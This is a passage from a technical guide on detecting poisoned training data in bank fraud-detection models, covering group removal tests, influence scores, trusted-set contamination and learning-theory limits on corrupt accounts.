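
The researchers then varied the share of dishonest devices and the number of examples per device. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the artificial data with no defence and after the group removal test.

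| Dishonest devices | 10 examples each: no defence | 10 each: after test | 50 each: no defence | 50 each: after test | 70 each: no defence | 70 each: after test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.4 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 20% | 50.1 | 75.4 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| 30% | 50.0 | 66.5 | 50.2 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 76.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
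| 60% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 72.8 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 59.8 |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the test restored many models that the attack had made useless. When only 10% of devices were dishonest, however, it made the model worse with 50 examples per device and improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points with 70. RONI, which judges each example separately, reached 89.0% and 90.1% accuracy in those two cases. Of the cases in the table, these two are the most similar to a bank where most accounts are honest and hold many payments.

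The test can do harm when poison is rare because most of the groups it examines are honest. Removing an honest group changes measured performance slightly, sometimes improving it by chance, and the 2017 algorithm deletes the group whenever performance improves. Suppose this happens to 30% of honest groups. With nine honest devices and one dishonest one, the algorithm would delete about three honest devices to find the dishonest one. At a bank with 10 poisoned accounts among 100,000, it would delete about 30,000 honest accounts to find at most 10 poisoned ones.

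Lost data alone probably doesn't explain the fall to 83.4%. A model trained only on honest examples reached 87.3% with 10 examples per device, a fifth of the honest data available with 50 per device. Losing data would produce a lower score than that only if the test deleted more than four fifths of the honest devices. More likely, in some runs the test deleted honest devices and kept the dishonest one, so poison made up a larger share of the remaining data.

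### A performance measure for rare fraud

A bank has to change the test in several ways before using it on payments, starting with the measure of performance. Baracaldo and colleagues used accuracy but note that any measure would work. The patent application also mentions F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

A more direct choice is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The bank sets each model's alert threshold so that it flags, say, 0.4% of the trusted legitimate payments, and compares how many trusted frauds each model catches. If both models used the same threshold and removing an account raised all the scores a little, the new model would catch more fraud simply by flagging more payments.

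The bank should also calculate recall separately for each important type of fraud. Suppose 20 of the 400 trusted frauds involve gift cards and the poison makes the model miss 10 of them. Overall recall falls by 2.5 percentage points, but recall for gift card fraud falls by 50.

Recall changes only when a fraud's score crosses the alert threshold, but *log loss* also reflects smaller changes. When the model assigns probability *p* to a fraud, the log loss is −ln *p*, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.69 even if the payment still triggers an alert. Log loss is useful for spotting accounts with weak effects, but it can also change without affecting which payments investigators see. A bank can use it to choose accounts for a closer look and then check whether recall also changes.

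### Enough trusted frauds

The bank should build its trusted set from several hundred confirmed frauds and a separate random sample of verified legitimate payments. A single random sample of all payments would contain too few frauds. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 10,000 verified payments will contain about 10 frauds, and missing one would lower recall by about 10 percentage points. Sampling the two classes separately doesn't distort recall or the false positive rate, because the bank calculates each within one class, but it does distort accuracy, precision and F1, which depend on the mix of fraud and legitimate payments.

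Both models are tested on the same trusted frauds, so only the frauds that one catches and the other misses count in the comparison. Suppose that removing an account makes the model catch 9 frauds it had missed and miss 3 it had caught. If the account had no effect, each of these 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 9 of the 12 would be improvements about 7% of the time. That is weak evidence against one account, and among thousands of accounts, many honest ones would show the same result by chance.

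The source of the trusted frauds also matters, because investigators confirm mostly frauds that the current model has flagged, and a successful poisoner's frauds are the ones it misses. Investigators can find missed frauds by checking random payments, but if 20 of every 100,000 payments are undetected frauds, they must verify about 5,000 payments to find one. Frauds that cardholders report weeks later are an easier source, because the model has often missed them.

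A payment counts as verified legitimate only if someone has checked it with the cardholder; a month without a dispute isn't enough. But the gift card fraudster will truthfully confirm making the weekly purchases, so when the bank tests an account, it should leave that account's own payments out of the trusted set.

### Calibrating the threshold

The threshold *ε* should reflect how much performance changes when the bank removes an honest group. In 2018, Baracaldo and colleagues described a way to estimate this change. They removed one group's worth of random data from the untrusted set and took the same amount of legitimate data from the trusted set. They trained models with and without the legitimate data and measured the difference in performance on the remaining trusted examples. After 20 trials, they set the threshold at the average change plus one standard deviation.

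This procedure uses up trusted examples, which a bank can hardly spare. The bank can instead remove randomly chosen accounts from the untrusted data, one at a time, and record how performance changes. These accounts should have about as many payments as the account under test. Since most accounts are honest, the changes show roughly the effect of removing an honest account. Any poisoned accounts in the sample raise the threshold slightly, so the test may miss a few poisoned accounts.

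Each comparison group should be one customer's whole account. Fifty payments from fifty customers are more varied than fifty from one customer, so removing them usually changes the model less. A threshold based on mixed groups would therefore be too low and would flag honest customers just for having regular habits.

The threshold of one standard deviation is also too low for a bank. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest accounts exceed it, or 16,000 in 100,000. Twenty trials are too few to set a much stricter threshold, because they contain almost no extreme results. A thousand random accounts show more accurately how large a chance improvement can get.

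This kind of calibration measures false alarms but not missed poison. To estimate how often the test misses poison, the bank can plant some in a copy of its training data, for example by adding a year of gift card purchases to one account, and see whether the test flags that account. If the test misses planted poison, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the data is clean.

### Computing cost

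Suppose a bank trains on 5 million payments from 100,000 accounts, and each training run takes 2 minutes on one machine.

| What the bank removes in each run | Training runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | 5,000,000 | about 19 years |
| One account | 100,000 | about 139 days |
| A bundle of 100 accounts | 1,000 | about 33 hours |

Testing accounts is 50 times faster than testing payments because the average account holds 50 payments. The first row assumes full retraining, which RONI avoids by training on very small samples. This may explain why Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues found the group test only two to three times faster than RONI in their experiment.

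A hundred machines could test all the accounts in about 33 hours, but the bank would have to test every account against the same full data set instead of deleting flagged accounts along the way. A bank that retrains every day still couldn't finish the audit before the next model is due. It could instead audit once a month, or test only the accounts that could have influenced a particular decision. If 300 accounts have bought gift cards from the shop in question, testing them takes 10 hours on one machine.

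Bundling accounts takes less computation but makes the test less sensitive. If one account in a bundle of 100 is poisoned, removing the bundle deletes 50 poisoned payments and about 4,950 honest ones. The benefit of removing the poison stays the same, but the 99 honest accounts add their own chance effects. If these are independent, their combined effect is about ten times that of one account, which may hide a poisoned account that would have stood out on its own. Losing honest payments that are useful to the model can also cancel out the improvement.

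The bank could sort the accounts into new random bundles several times and average the results for each account. Making up for a tenfold increase in noise would take about 100 rounds, or 139 days again. Bundling works better when poison is likely to collect in a few bundles, so the bank could, for example, group accounts opened from the same block of IP addresses. When a bundle looks harmful, testing its 100 accounts individually takes another 3 hours and 20 minutes.

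Baracaldo and colleagues suggest another approach for data with many groups, which is to choose 10 to 20 groups at random, train one model on these and another on these plus the group under test, and repeat the comparison several times. The tested group then makes up a larger share of the training data, and each run is fast. With 50 payments per account, however, 20 accounts supply only 1,000 payments and probably one fraud, which is too little to train a fraud model. A bank would have to add the same set of known frauds to every run. It would also have to check how flagged accounts affect the full model, since an account that changes a small model may not noticeably change the full one.

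### Estimating influence without retraining

An *influence score* estimates how strongly an example or group pushed the model towards a given prediction. One way to calculate it is with *influence functions*, which estimate what would happen if the bank reduced an example's weight in training by a tiny amount, and then extend the result in a straight line to complete removal. For a group *S*, the estimated change in a quantity *f*, such as the loss on the trusted set, is

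*I*(*S*) = ∇*f* · *H*<sup>−1</sup> · Σ*g<sub>i</sub>*

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* and ∇*f* are gradients, which describe how example *i*'s loss and *f* change with the model's parameters. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the total training loss. If removing a group is estimated to lower the loss on the trusted set, the group was probably harmful. The bank calculates a score for every payment from one trained model and adds up the scores for each account, so it doesn't have to retrain.

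The estimates can be very accurate for single examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reports that they closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on handwritten digits. Estimating the effect of removing a group is harder because removing many examples changes the model more, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

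In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five data sets and retrained a logistic regression model without each group. The groups contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and many were made up of similar examples. The influence function estimates ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical order. The estimated sizes of the effects were often far off and usually too small.

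They also tested groups that resemble a bank's accounts, each consisting of everything one paid contributor had written for a large collection of sentence pairs. The correlation was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, but still high enough to help a bank decide which accounts to leave out first when retraining.

One of their derivations shows how such a ranking can go wrong. If an account contains *n* identical payments, the real change in the model's raw score for a test payment is approximately the estimate *I*(*S*) / (1 − *nc*), where *nc* is roughly the account's share of the model's evidence about that kind of payment. The real change is about 1.1 times *I*(*S*) when that share is 10%, and about ten times when it is 90%. The gift card fraudster who dominates sales at a small shop could therefore rank well below accounts that do less harm.

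An error in the opposite direction can occur when a group contains near-duplicates of a harmful example. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the first removals lower the loss more than later ones, but adding up the scores counts every removal in full. Their correction adds a term for each pair of examples in the group, based on whether the two affect the loss in similar ways.

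The correction was tested on groups of similar examples in six combinations of data set and model, some of which used neural networks. On handwritten digits, the uncorrected estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining, but on the harder combinations they barely correlated at all. The correction raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. This matters for a bank because a poisoner's payments may well be near-duplicates of one another.

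None of these experiments used decision trees, which are common in fraud detection. The formula requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A tree splits payments at fixed values, such as amounts above €500, so it needs a different approximation. The formula also can't estimate recall directly, because recall changes in jumps, but it works with log loss.

Influence scores are therefore better for choosing which accounts to test than for deciding which to delete. A bank could retrain the model with one account left out at a time, for the 500 accounts that look most harmful and 500 others chosen at random, which would take about 33 hours in the example above. It could use the runs for the random accounts to check how well the estimates match retraining on its own data and to calibrate its threshold.

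### Available software

The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes versions of both tests in its `art.defences.detector.poison` module. The `ProvenanceDefense` class tests groups, with or without trusted data, and `RONIDefense` tests single examples.

The default settings of `ProvenanceDefense` don't suit fraud detection. It measures accuracy and uses a threshold of 0.2, so it flags a group only if removing it improves accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A fraud model that is 99.5% accurate can't improve by that much, so the test would never flag anything. A bank would need to change at least the threshold and the measure. According to the documentation, `RONIDefense` accepts a user-written measure, but `ProvenanceDefense` takes the name of an existing one. To use recall at a fixed false positive rate, a bank will probably have to write the group test itself, which takes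 little code.

In mid-2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry describes a security flaw in that version and earlier ones. The flaw is in a component that loads saved models for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs, and it lets an attacker who can supply the model file run code on the bank's machine. The poison tests are in a different part of the toolbox, but a bank that installs the toolbox should avoid the affected component or load only model files it has made itself.

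## Testing groups when no examples can be trusted

A bank may be unable to build a trusted set, or may unknowingly build one that contains poison. Verification is slow and costly, and the labels that arrive quickly come from the riskiest cards, as *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out. Treating old, undisputed payments as verified is cheaper but lets in unnoticed frauds, because some customers rarely check their card statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes.

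### Poison in the trusted set

According to *SAGE*, five defences that rely on clean examples collapse once less than 1% of those examples are poisoned. The finding comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, whose results are more varied than this summary suggests. They tested the five defences on images, first with a clean set and then with a contaminated one:

| Defence | What the figures measure | Clean set | Share poisoned | Contaminated set |
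|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images detected | 99.95% | 1% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones (50% is guessing) | 99.92% | 1% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Attacks that still succeed after repair | 12.58% | 0.8% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attacks that still succeed after repair | 18.83% | 3% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on partly mislabeled data | 91.18% | 20% | 81.84% |

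Only I-BAU failed when less than 1% of the examples in its clean set were poisoned. For the Frequency Detector, 1% was a single poisoned image among 100. Even with a fifth of its clean set mislabeled, MW-Net beat an undefended model, which reached 69.99%.

These defences are different from the group removal test, which uses trusted examples only to compare models. But a little contamination can mislead that test too. Suppose a bank compares models on 10,000 supposedly legitimate payments and sets each model's alert threshold so that it flags 40 of them. Unknown to the bank, 30 of the 10,000 are gift card frauds. The poisoned model gives these frauds low scores, so all 40 payments it flags are legitimate. A model trained without the fraudster's account gives the 30 frauds high scores, so they make up 30 of the 40 payments it flags. To keep the total at 40, the bank has to raise this model's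 threshold until it flags only 10 legitimate payments, which makes it catch fewer frauds of other kinds. Contamination of 0.3% could therefore make removing the poison look harmful.

Careful inspection may not make the set pure enough. Zeng, Pan and colleagues gave inspectors sets of 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the images with flipped labels but also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At those rates, about 1% of the images they accepted would still be poisoned. Inspectors mostly missed images in which only the features had been altered, so with that kind of attack over 9% of the accepted images would be poisoned.

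Existing automated methods did no better. In one test, 83.3% of the images chosen at random were clean, compared with only 72.0% of those chosen by a kind of influence score based on how much each image affected the model's training loss.

Zeng and colleagues therefore built their own method, META-SIFT. It assumes that poison differs from the clean majority, and searches for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. The method produced completely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. However, when *SAGE* used its ranking to delete the 1,000 most suspicious images, this removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones on average. Both results can hold because a method can identify some clean examples without being able to locate the poison. A bank would have a further difficulty because the gift card fraudster's purchases are genuine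 and paid for, so they may not differ from honest ones in the way META-SIFT requires.

### Using confirmed poison as a reference

*SAGE* proposes a much smaller verified set that includes poisoned examples as well as clean ones. The default set has 22 images: two clean images from each of ten classes, and two that experts have confirmed as poisoned. A neural network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar each unverified image *i* is to each verified image *j*. The method then calculates a poison score:

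*ĝ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>g<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* grows exponentially with similarity. The method deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5, which happens when the two poisoned examples have at least as much total weight as the twenty clean ones.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in attacks that used no trigger, and those attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It deleted 1.5% to 2% of the training data, and between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. It did less well on a larger image collection, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. Backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, compared with about 90% or more without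 a defence.

The clean examples had to cover every class. The method wrongly deleted about 200 clean images when given two examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were drawn at random. A bank adapting the method would therefore want verified payments from every important type of customer and purchase, and at least one confirmed case of poisoning.

All of the tests used images. *SAGE* did not test what happens when one of the "clean" examples is poisoned, or when an attacker varies the poison so that one confirmed case reveals little about the rest.

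### Splitting each account in two

Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a version of the group removal test that needs no verified examples. Their Algorithm 2 takes its evaluation data from the same untrusted payments as its training data:

1. Sort all payments into groups by account.
2. Put a random half of each account's payments in the training data and the other half in the evaluation data.
3. Train one model on all the training data and another on the training data without the account under test.
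4. Leave that account out of the evaluation data as well, and measure both models on what remains.
5. If the model trained without the account does better, flag the account and delete its payments from both halves.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other account.

The threshold *ε* applies here too. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues then rejoin the two halves and train the final model on the remaining data.

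These steps are a better guide for programming the method than the published pseudocode, which appears to contain a misprint. As written, the pseudocode's last deletion removes every evaluation payment except those of the flagged account. The patent application contains the same apparent misprint.

An even split weakens the effect of removing a poisoned account, because an account with 50 poisoned payments has only 25 in the training data. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox holds back 20% of the data for evaluation by default, which would leave about 40 of the 50 in training. Either split gives the bank plenty of evaluation data. If 5 million payments include 5,000 reported frauds, a 20% share contains about 1,000 of them, more than most banks could verify by hand.

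### Why an account must not help to grade itself

Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why step 4 is necessary. Each example has one feature, *x*, and a label of 0 or 1. The 200 honest examples have values of *x* spread around 0 with a variance of 10, and the probability that an example's label is 1 is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). The best boundary between the two classes is therefore at *x* = 0. A dishonest source adds 10 examples at *x* = 10 and 20 at *x* = 1, all labeled 0. Half of the examples are for training and half for evaluation. (The paper gives the total as 240, but these figures add up to 230.)

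| Model | Boundary | Accuracy with the source in the evaluation data | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 2.84 | 82% | 82% |
| Trained without the source | −0.20 | 78% | 93% |

Removing the poison from training moves the boundary almost to the right place, but measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78% because about ten of the poisoned examples at *x* = 1 are in the evaluation half. The poisoned model puts everything below 2.84 in class 0, which matches the false labels of the poisoned examples, so they count as correct. The repaired model puts them in class 1, so they count as errors. In an evaluation set of about 115 examples, ten extra errors lower accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, which outweighs the improvement on clean examples. When the source is also left out of the evaluation data, accuracy rises to 93% and the test flags the source.

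The same thing would happen with the gift card fraudster. Half of the fraudster's purchases would be in the evaluation data, labeled "legitimate". The better model, trained without the account, might flag some of them, and each flag would count as a false alarm. The bank can prevent this only because its records show which payments belong to the same account. RONI, which tests examples one at a time, has no such records linking the training and evaluation data.

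### What the experiments leave open

The simulation has only one dishonest source, so the evaluation data is clean once that source is removed. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues left a fuller evaluation of Algorithm 2 to later work. They also assumed that sources act independently, although one poisoned account can supply evaluation payments that protect another.

Baracaldo and colleagues did part of that evaluation in 2018, using handwritten 0s and 4s from simulated devices. Algorithm 2 improved the final model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25% it did no better than no defence, although they state elsewhere in the paper that the method still helps at that level. The results are averages of five trials. Neither paper tests Algorithm 2 on payments, where fraud is very rare and many labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to any attack.

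### When most labels share the same error

Leaving out the account under test doesn't correct the labels of other accounts. If most customers fail to notice a certain kind of fraud, most examples of it in the evaluation data are wrongly labeled as legitimate.

Suppose the evaluation data contains 100 gift card frauds committed with other customers' cards. Customers reported 20 of them, and the other 80 are labeled "legitimate". The poisoned model misses all 100. A model trained without the fraudster's account catches 50: 10 that customers reported and 40 that they didn't. Measured against the bank's labels, that is 10 more correct decisions and 40 more false alarms, so a gain of 50 correct decisions looks like a loss of 30.

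More generally, if removing an account corrects the model's decision on *m* payments, and a share *e* of those payments have wrong labels, the measured gain is

(1 − *e*)*m* − *em* = (1 − 2*e*)*m*

When 30% of the evaluation labels are wrong, the bank measures only 40% of the real gain, and small improvements may be indistinguishable from chance. At 50%, it measures no gain. Above 50%, the test's results are reversed, so it keeps poisoned accounts and may flag honest ones. For example, if a customer's careful reports of gift card fraud help the model catch it, the test would count that improvement as harm.

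More data with the same error doesn't help. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, proves a related limit for payments whose true labels have not yet arrived. The bank's records could be identical whether every payment the system has just approved is legitimate or every one is fraudulent. Any calculation based on those records gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't guarantee a low fraud rate unless the bank assumes something about the missing labels. For undisputed payments that nobody ever checks, this problem is permanent. The bank therefore needs some labels that don't depend on the model's score or on whether the cardholder notices fraud.

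### Investigating a random sample

One way to get such labels is to choose payments at random and have investigators check each one, whatever its score. Because fraud is rare, this can take very large samples. In a data set of European card payments that Deng uses, 492 of 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%, are frauds. The table shows how many payments a bank would have to investigate for different purposes:

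| Purpose | Payments to investigate |
|---|---|
| Find about 400 frauds for a trusted set, if 0.17% of payments are frauds | about 232,000 |
| Show that less than 0.1% of approved payments are undetected frauds | 2,995 |
| Show that less than 0.02% are | 14,978 |
| Show that less than 0.1% are, if the share may have risen by 0.05 percentage points since the sample | 5,990 |

The last three rows use Deng's formula for the smallest possible sample,

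*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − (*α* − *ρ*)), rounded up.

Here *α* is the highest acceptable share of fraud, *ρ* is the allowance for change since the sample, and *δ* is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, set at 5% in the table. If *ρ* is as large as *α*, no sample is big enough. The formula assumes that investigators find no fraud in the sample. Even if the real share were only 0.02%, a sample of 2,995 would contain at least one fraud about 45% of the time, and the bank would then need a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

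A random sample of a few thousand payments can therefore show whether the default labels are broadly reliable, but it can't replace a trusted set of frauds. The bank can learn more from the same amount of checking by sampling within one category. If investigators check 300 random gift card purchases labeled "legitimate" and find 15 frauds, about 5% of the "legitimate" labels in that category are wrong.

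Investigators' own mistakes matter more when fraud is rare. If they wrongly mark one in 1,000 legitimate payments as fraud, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 legitimate payments marked as fraud alongside about 17 real frauds. The bank should have a second investigator check every payment marked as fraud, which here means only about 27.

Random audits also take staff time away from other work. Deng simulated a system that approves online payments automatically only where random audits show that this is safe, and sends the rest to staff. When the system audited 5% of payments, staff reviewed 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. The share reviewed by staff fell to 23.2% when 10% of payments were audited, but rose to 37.6% at 30% because the audits themselves added so much work.

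Researchers disagree about how much randomness to use when choosing which cases to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can get a false picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites experiments on card data in which investigating the highest-scoring payments improved the model most. That may well be the best way to collect training data, but an audit has to measure what the model misses, and investigating only the highest-scoring payments can't show that.

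As a compromise, the bank can select payments in proportion to their scores. A payment with a 1% score is then ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a 0.1% score, so the bank must give it a tenth of the weight when calculating overall rates. The sample will contain more frauds than a random one. But successful poisoning gives frauds low scores, so few of those frauds will be chosen and each will carry a large weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

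### Checking where the two models disagree

A bank can investigate far fewer payments to decide about one account, because it needs correct labels only where the two models disagree. The gift card example has 50 such payments. If investigators contact the 50 cardholders and confirm the frauds, the measured result changes from a loss of 30 correct decisions to a gain of 50.

The bank can't do this for every account, so it should choose those whose removal changes many more decisions, in either direction, than removing randomly chosen accounts of similar size. It shouldn't choose them by how much their removal improves the model's measured performance, since wrong labels may have reversed that result. Some of the chosen accounts will belong to honest customers with unusual habits, and the investigators' answers should clear them. The check fails if the attacker also controls the accounts on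 which the models disagree, because whoever answers the phone will then confirm that the payments are genuine.

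## Judging how many corrupt accounts the method can withstand

Every test described so far needs most of the data to be uncorrupted. Learning theory partly answers how many accounts an attacker can corrupt before no method can recover a good model. The answer depends on whether the learner knows which examples came from the same account.

### Why a single pool of data has a limit

Suppose a bank wants to estimate what share of a shop's gift card sales are fraudulent, and an attacker supplies 5% of the examples. If the true share is zero, the attacker can label all of their examples as fraud, so 5% of the data is labeled fraud. If the true share is 5%, the attacker can supply examples with the same mix as everyone else's, and 5% of the data is again labeled fraud. The bank can't tell the two cases apart, so in one of them its estimate will be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points. More data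 doesn't help if the attacker supplies 5% of that too. This argument comes from *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020), which states it for any quantity with two possible outcomes.

Models that classify payments face the same limit. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) cites two classic results about an attacker who corrupts a fixed fraction *a* of one data set. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no algorithm can guarantee an error below *a*/(1 − *a*), which is about 5.3% when *a* is 5%. Bshouty and colleagues later showed that if the attacker sees the data before choosing which examples to corrupt, no algorithm can get its error below 2*a*, or 10%, more than half the time. Both limits are worst cases, so a particular bank's data may be easier to learn from, but no amount of data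 removes them.

### What changes when the data comes in groups

Now suppose the gift card examples come from 1,000 accounts with many purchases each, and the attacker controls 50 of the accounts. If the true share of fraud is zero, 950 accounts show no fraud and 50 show only fraud. If it is 5%, nearly every account shows some fraud. The pooled data is the same in both cases, but the breakdown by account distinguishes them.

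Konstantinov and colleagues turned this idea into three theorems. They consider *N* accounts with *m* payments each, where *k* accounts are honest and a fraction *a* are corrupt. The attacker knows all the data and the learning algorithm, and can rewrite the corrupt accounts in any way.

The first theorem says that learning is possible if fewer than half of the accounts are corrupt. It concerns the *excess error*, the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best model of the same type. For many common types of model, there is a learner whose excess error shrinks roughly as

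1/√(*km*) + *a*/√*m*

The first term is the usual error from learning on *km* honest payments. The second is the error the attack adds, which equals the error from learning on a single account multiplied by the share of corrupt accounts. Both terms approach zero as the number of payments per account grows, but with a single corrupted pool, more payments can't bring the error to zero. The method doesn't require the value of *a*, and the second term is zero if no account is corrupt.

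According to the second theorem, a learner that merges all the accounts into one data set loses this guarantee, even if it then uses a robust training method. For some data and some attack, the learner's error has a more than 1 in 20 chance of exceeding *a*/(8(1 − *a*)), however many payments each account has. The attacker is no stronger than in the first theorem, so the learner fails only because it has discarded the account numbers.

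The third theorem sets a limit for every learner, including those that use the account numbers. For some data and some attack, the error exceeds *a*/(8*m*), again with a probability of more than 1 in 20. This limit doesn't depend on *N*, so adding accounts can't remove it if the attacker keeps the same share.

### The filter behind the first theorem

The learner in the first theorem filters the accounts and then trains an ordinary model on those it keeps. To compare two accounts *i* and *j*, it uses a distance called the *discrepancy*:

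*d*(*i*, *j*) = the largest value of |error of *h* on *i* − error of *h* on *j*| over all models *h* of the chosen type

If some possible model makes errors on 2% of one account's payments and 30% of the other's, the discrepancy is at least 28 percentage points. If every possible model does about equally well on both accounts, it matters little which account the bank trains on.

The filter keeps an account if its discrepancy from at least half of the other accounts is below a threshold. Honest accounts pass because they resemble one another and are in the majority. Corrupt accounts make up less than half of the others, so a corrupt account can pass only by resembling at least one honest account. This resemblance limits the harm it can do, so the filter doesn't need to identify it as corrupt.

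The threshold has to allow for chance differences between honest accounts. If a model is wrong on 10% of payments overall, its error rate on an account will typically vary by about 7 percentage points if the account has 20 payments, and by about 0.7 points if it has 2,000. The filter must allow larger deviations for accounts with few payments, and the term *a*/√*m* comes from an attacker's ability to exploit that allowance.

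The filter shows that a solution exists, but a bank can't easily run it. Finding the discrepancy between two accounts means searching over every possible model, and 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. Konstantinov and colleagues did not analyze how much computation the filter needs. Their guarantee applies only to this filter, and nobody has proved a similar one for the group removal test.

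### The numbers for 1,000 accounts

The table applies the theorems to a set of accounts, 5% of which are corrupt. In the Indian bank data described earlier, an average account would make 20 payments in about two weeks and 2,000 in about four years. The first two rows leave out constants, so they show how the error changes but not how large it would be.

| Quantity | 20 payments per account | 2,000 payments per account |
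|---|---|---|
| 1/√(*km*) + *a*/√*m*, with 1,000 accounts | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| The same, with 100,000 accounts | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Limit for any learner, *a*/(8*m*) | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Limit for a learner that merges accounts | 0.66% | 0.66% |

A thousand accounts with 2,000 payments each contain as much data as 100,000 accounts with 20 each, but the first arrangement gives 0.18% and the second 1.2%. With 20 payments per account, even an unlimited number of accounts would lower the figure only to 1.1%, because the term *a*/√*m* doesn't depend on the number of accounts. Accounts with few transactions therefore gain little from this protection.

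This holds only if the attacker's share stays fixed. If the attacker can afford just 50 accounts, and the bank grows from 1,000 to 100,000 accounts, the corrupt share falls from 5% to 0.05% and the second term becomes a hundred times smaller. Growth makes a bank safer against a fraudster with a fixed budget, but not against mule accounts that multiply as fast as its customers. New customers are the hardest to protect, because they have few payments and may include an unusually high share of mules.

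The constants matter a great deal. With 1,000 accounts, 20 payments per account and a guarantee that holds 95% of the time, the full formula for the first theorem gives an upper bound on excess error of more than 54%, which is too high to be useful. With 2,000 payments per account, the bound is more than 5.4%. Proofs of this kind usually overstate the error, so a real model might do much better, but a bank can't use the theorem to certify it.

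Even 0.18% would be a weak guarantee for a fraud model. In the European card data mentioned earlier, 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, so a model that flagged nothing would have an error of 0.17% and satisfy the guarantee. To bring the term *a*/√*m* down to a tenth of the fraud rate, each account would need about 86,000 payments.

The theory is more encouraging for banks that pool their data, because each bank is then a group with a very large *m*. Suppose ten banks contribute a million payments each and one of them is corrupt. The formula gives about 0.04%, compared with 0.1% for an honest bank that learns only from its own data. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest participants can gain from sharing data even when some others are malicious.

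### How an attacker hides among rare payments

The proof of the third theorem describes an attack that resembles the gift card fraudster's. It uses one common kind of payment, which everyone labels correctly, and one rare kind, whose correct label the bank has to learn. With 5% of accounts corrupt and 20 payments per account, the rare kind makes up 1 in 800 payments. Among 1,000 accounts, about 24 honest ones will contain such a payment.

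The attacker copies each of those 24 accounts into one of their own 50 accounts and reverses the label on the rare payment. The bank now has 24 accounts in which the payment is labeled fraud and 24 otherwise identical accounts in which it is labeled legitimate. No filter can identify the honest set. If the bank grew a hundredfold, both sets would grow with it, so the problem would remain.

With 2,000 payments per account, the attack works only on kinds of payment that are 1 in 80,000 or rarer. More common kinds would appear in more honest accounts than the attacker could copy. Longer histories therefore restrict the attack to rarer kinds of payment, but they never rule it out.

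A real fraudster can't see other customers' accounts, so copying them exactly is unrealistic. But the proof shows that the attacker needs to outnumber only the honest accounts that contain the relevant kind of payment. If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent and fraud is spread evenly, only about 34 of 1,000 accounts with 20 payments each will contain any fraud, so an attacker with 50 accounts would outnumber them. In practice, one stolen card often produces several frauds, so even fewer accounts would contain any.

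### When honest customers differ

The three theorems assume that all honest accounts follow the same pattern and differ only by chance. But a student, a pensioner and a plumbing firm pay different amounts to different merchants at different hours, and more data makes these differences clearer. A strict filter would reject the plumbing firm as unusual, while a filter lenient enough to accept it would also accept any attacker whose behaviour is no more unusual.

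Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, allowed for such differences. A *batch* is a set of examples from one source, such as an account. They studied how well a learner can estimate the probabilities of a list of outcomes, such as the categories in which customers spend money. Each honest batch may follow its own probabilities, as long as these are within a distance *η* of the ones the learner wants to estimate. Jain and Orlitsky restate their lower limit on the error as

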